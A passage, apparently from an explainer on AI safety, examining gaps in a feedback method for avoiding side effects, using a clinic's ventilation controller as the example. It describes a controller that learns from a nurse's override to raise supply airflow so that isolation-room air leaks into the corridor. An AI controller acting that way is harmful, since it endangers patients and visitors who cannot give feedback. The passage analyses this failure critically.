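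The feedback method that Saisubramanian and colleagues tested covers only harms that appear immediately after an action. Suppose a visitor to the clinic catches an infection in the corridor and falls ill three days later. A controller that acts every five minutes will have acted 864 times by then, and the visitor may not connect the illness with the building. The method also misses harms that no single action causes, such as mold that grows only after ten humid days in a row.

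Feedback also comes only from people who can give it. A sedated patient can't adjust a thermostat, and the tenants next door may not know why their heating costs have risen. Saisubramanian and colleagues list bias in feedback as a general difficulty. A building that learns from overrides would be strongly biased toward people who are awake, present and close to the controls.

Feedback from these people can even make a hidden harm worse. Suppose a nurse in the isolation room feels warm and lowers the setpoint. The controller raises the supply air from 240 to 300 L/s, which is more than the exhaust fan removes, and air starts to flow into the corridor. The nurse is comfortable again and makes no further changes, so the controller learns that 300 L/s was the right choice.
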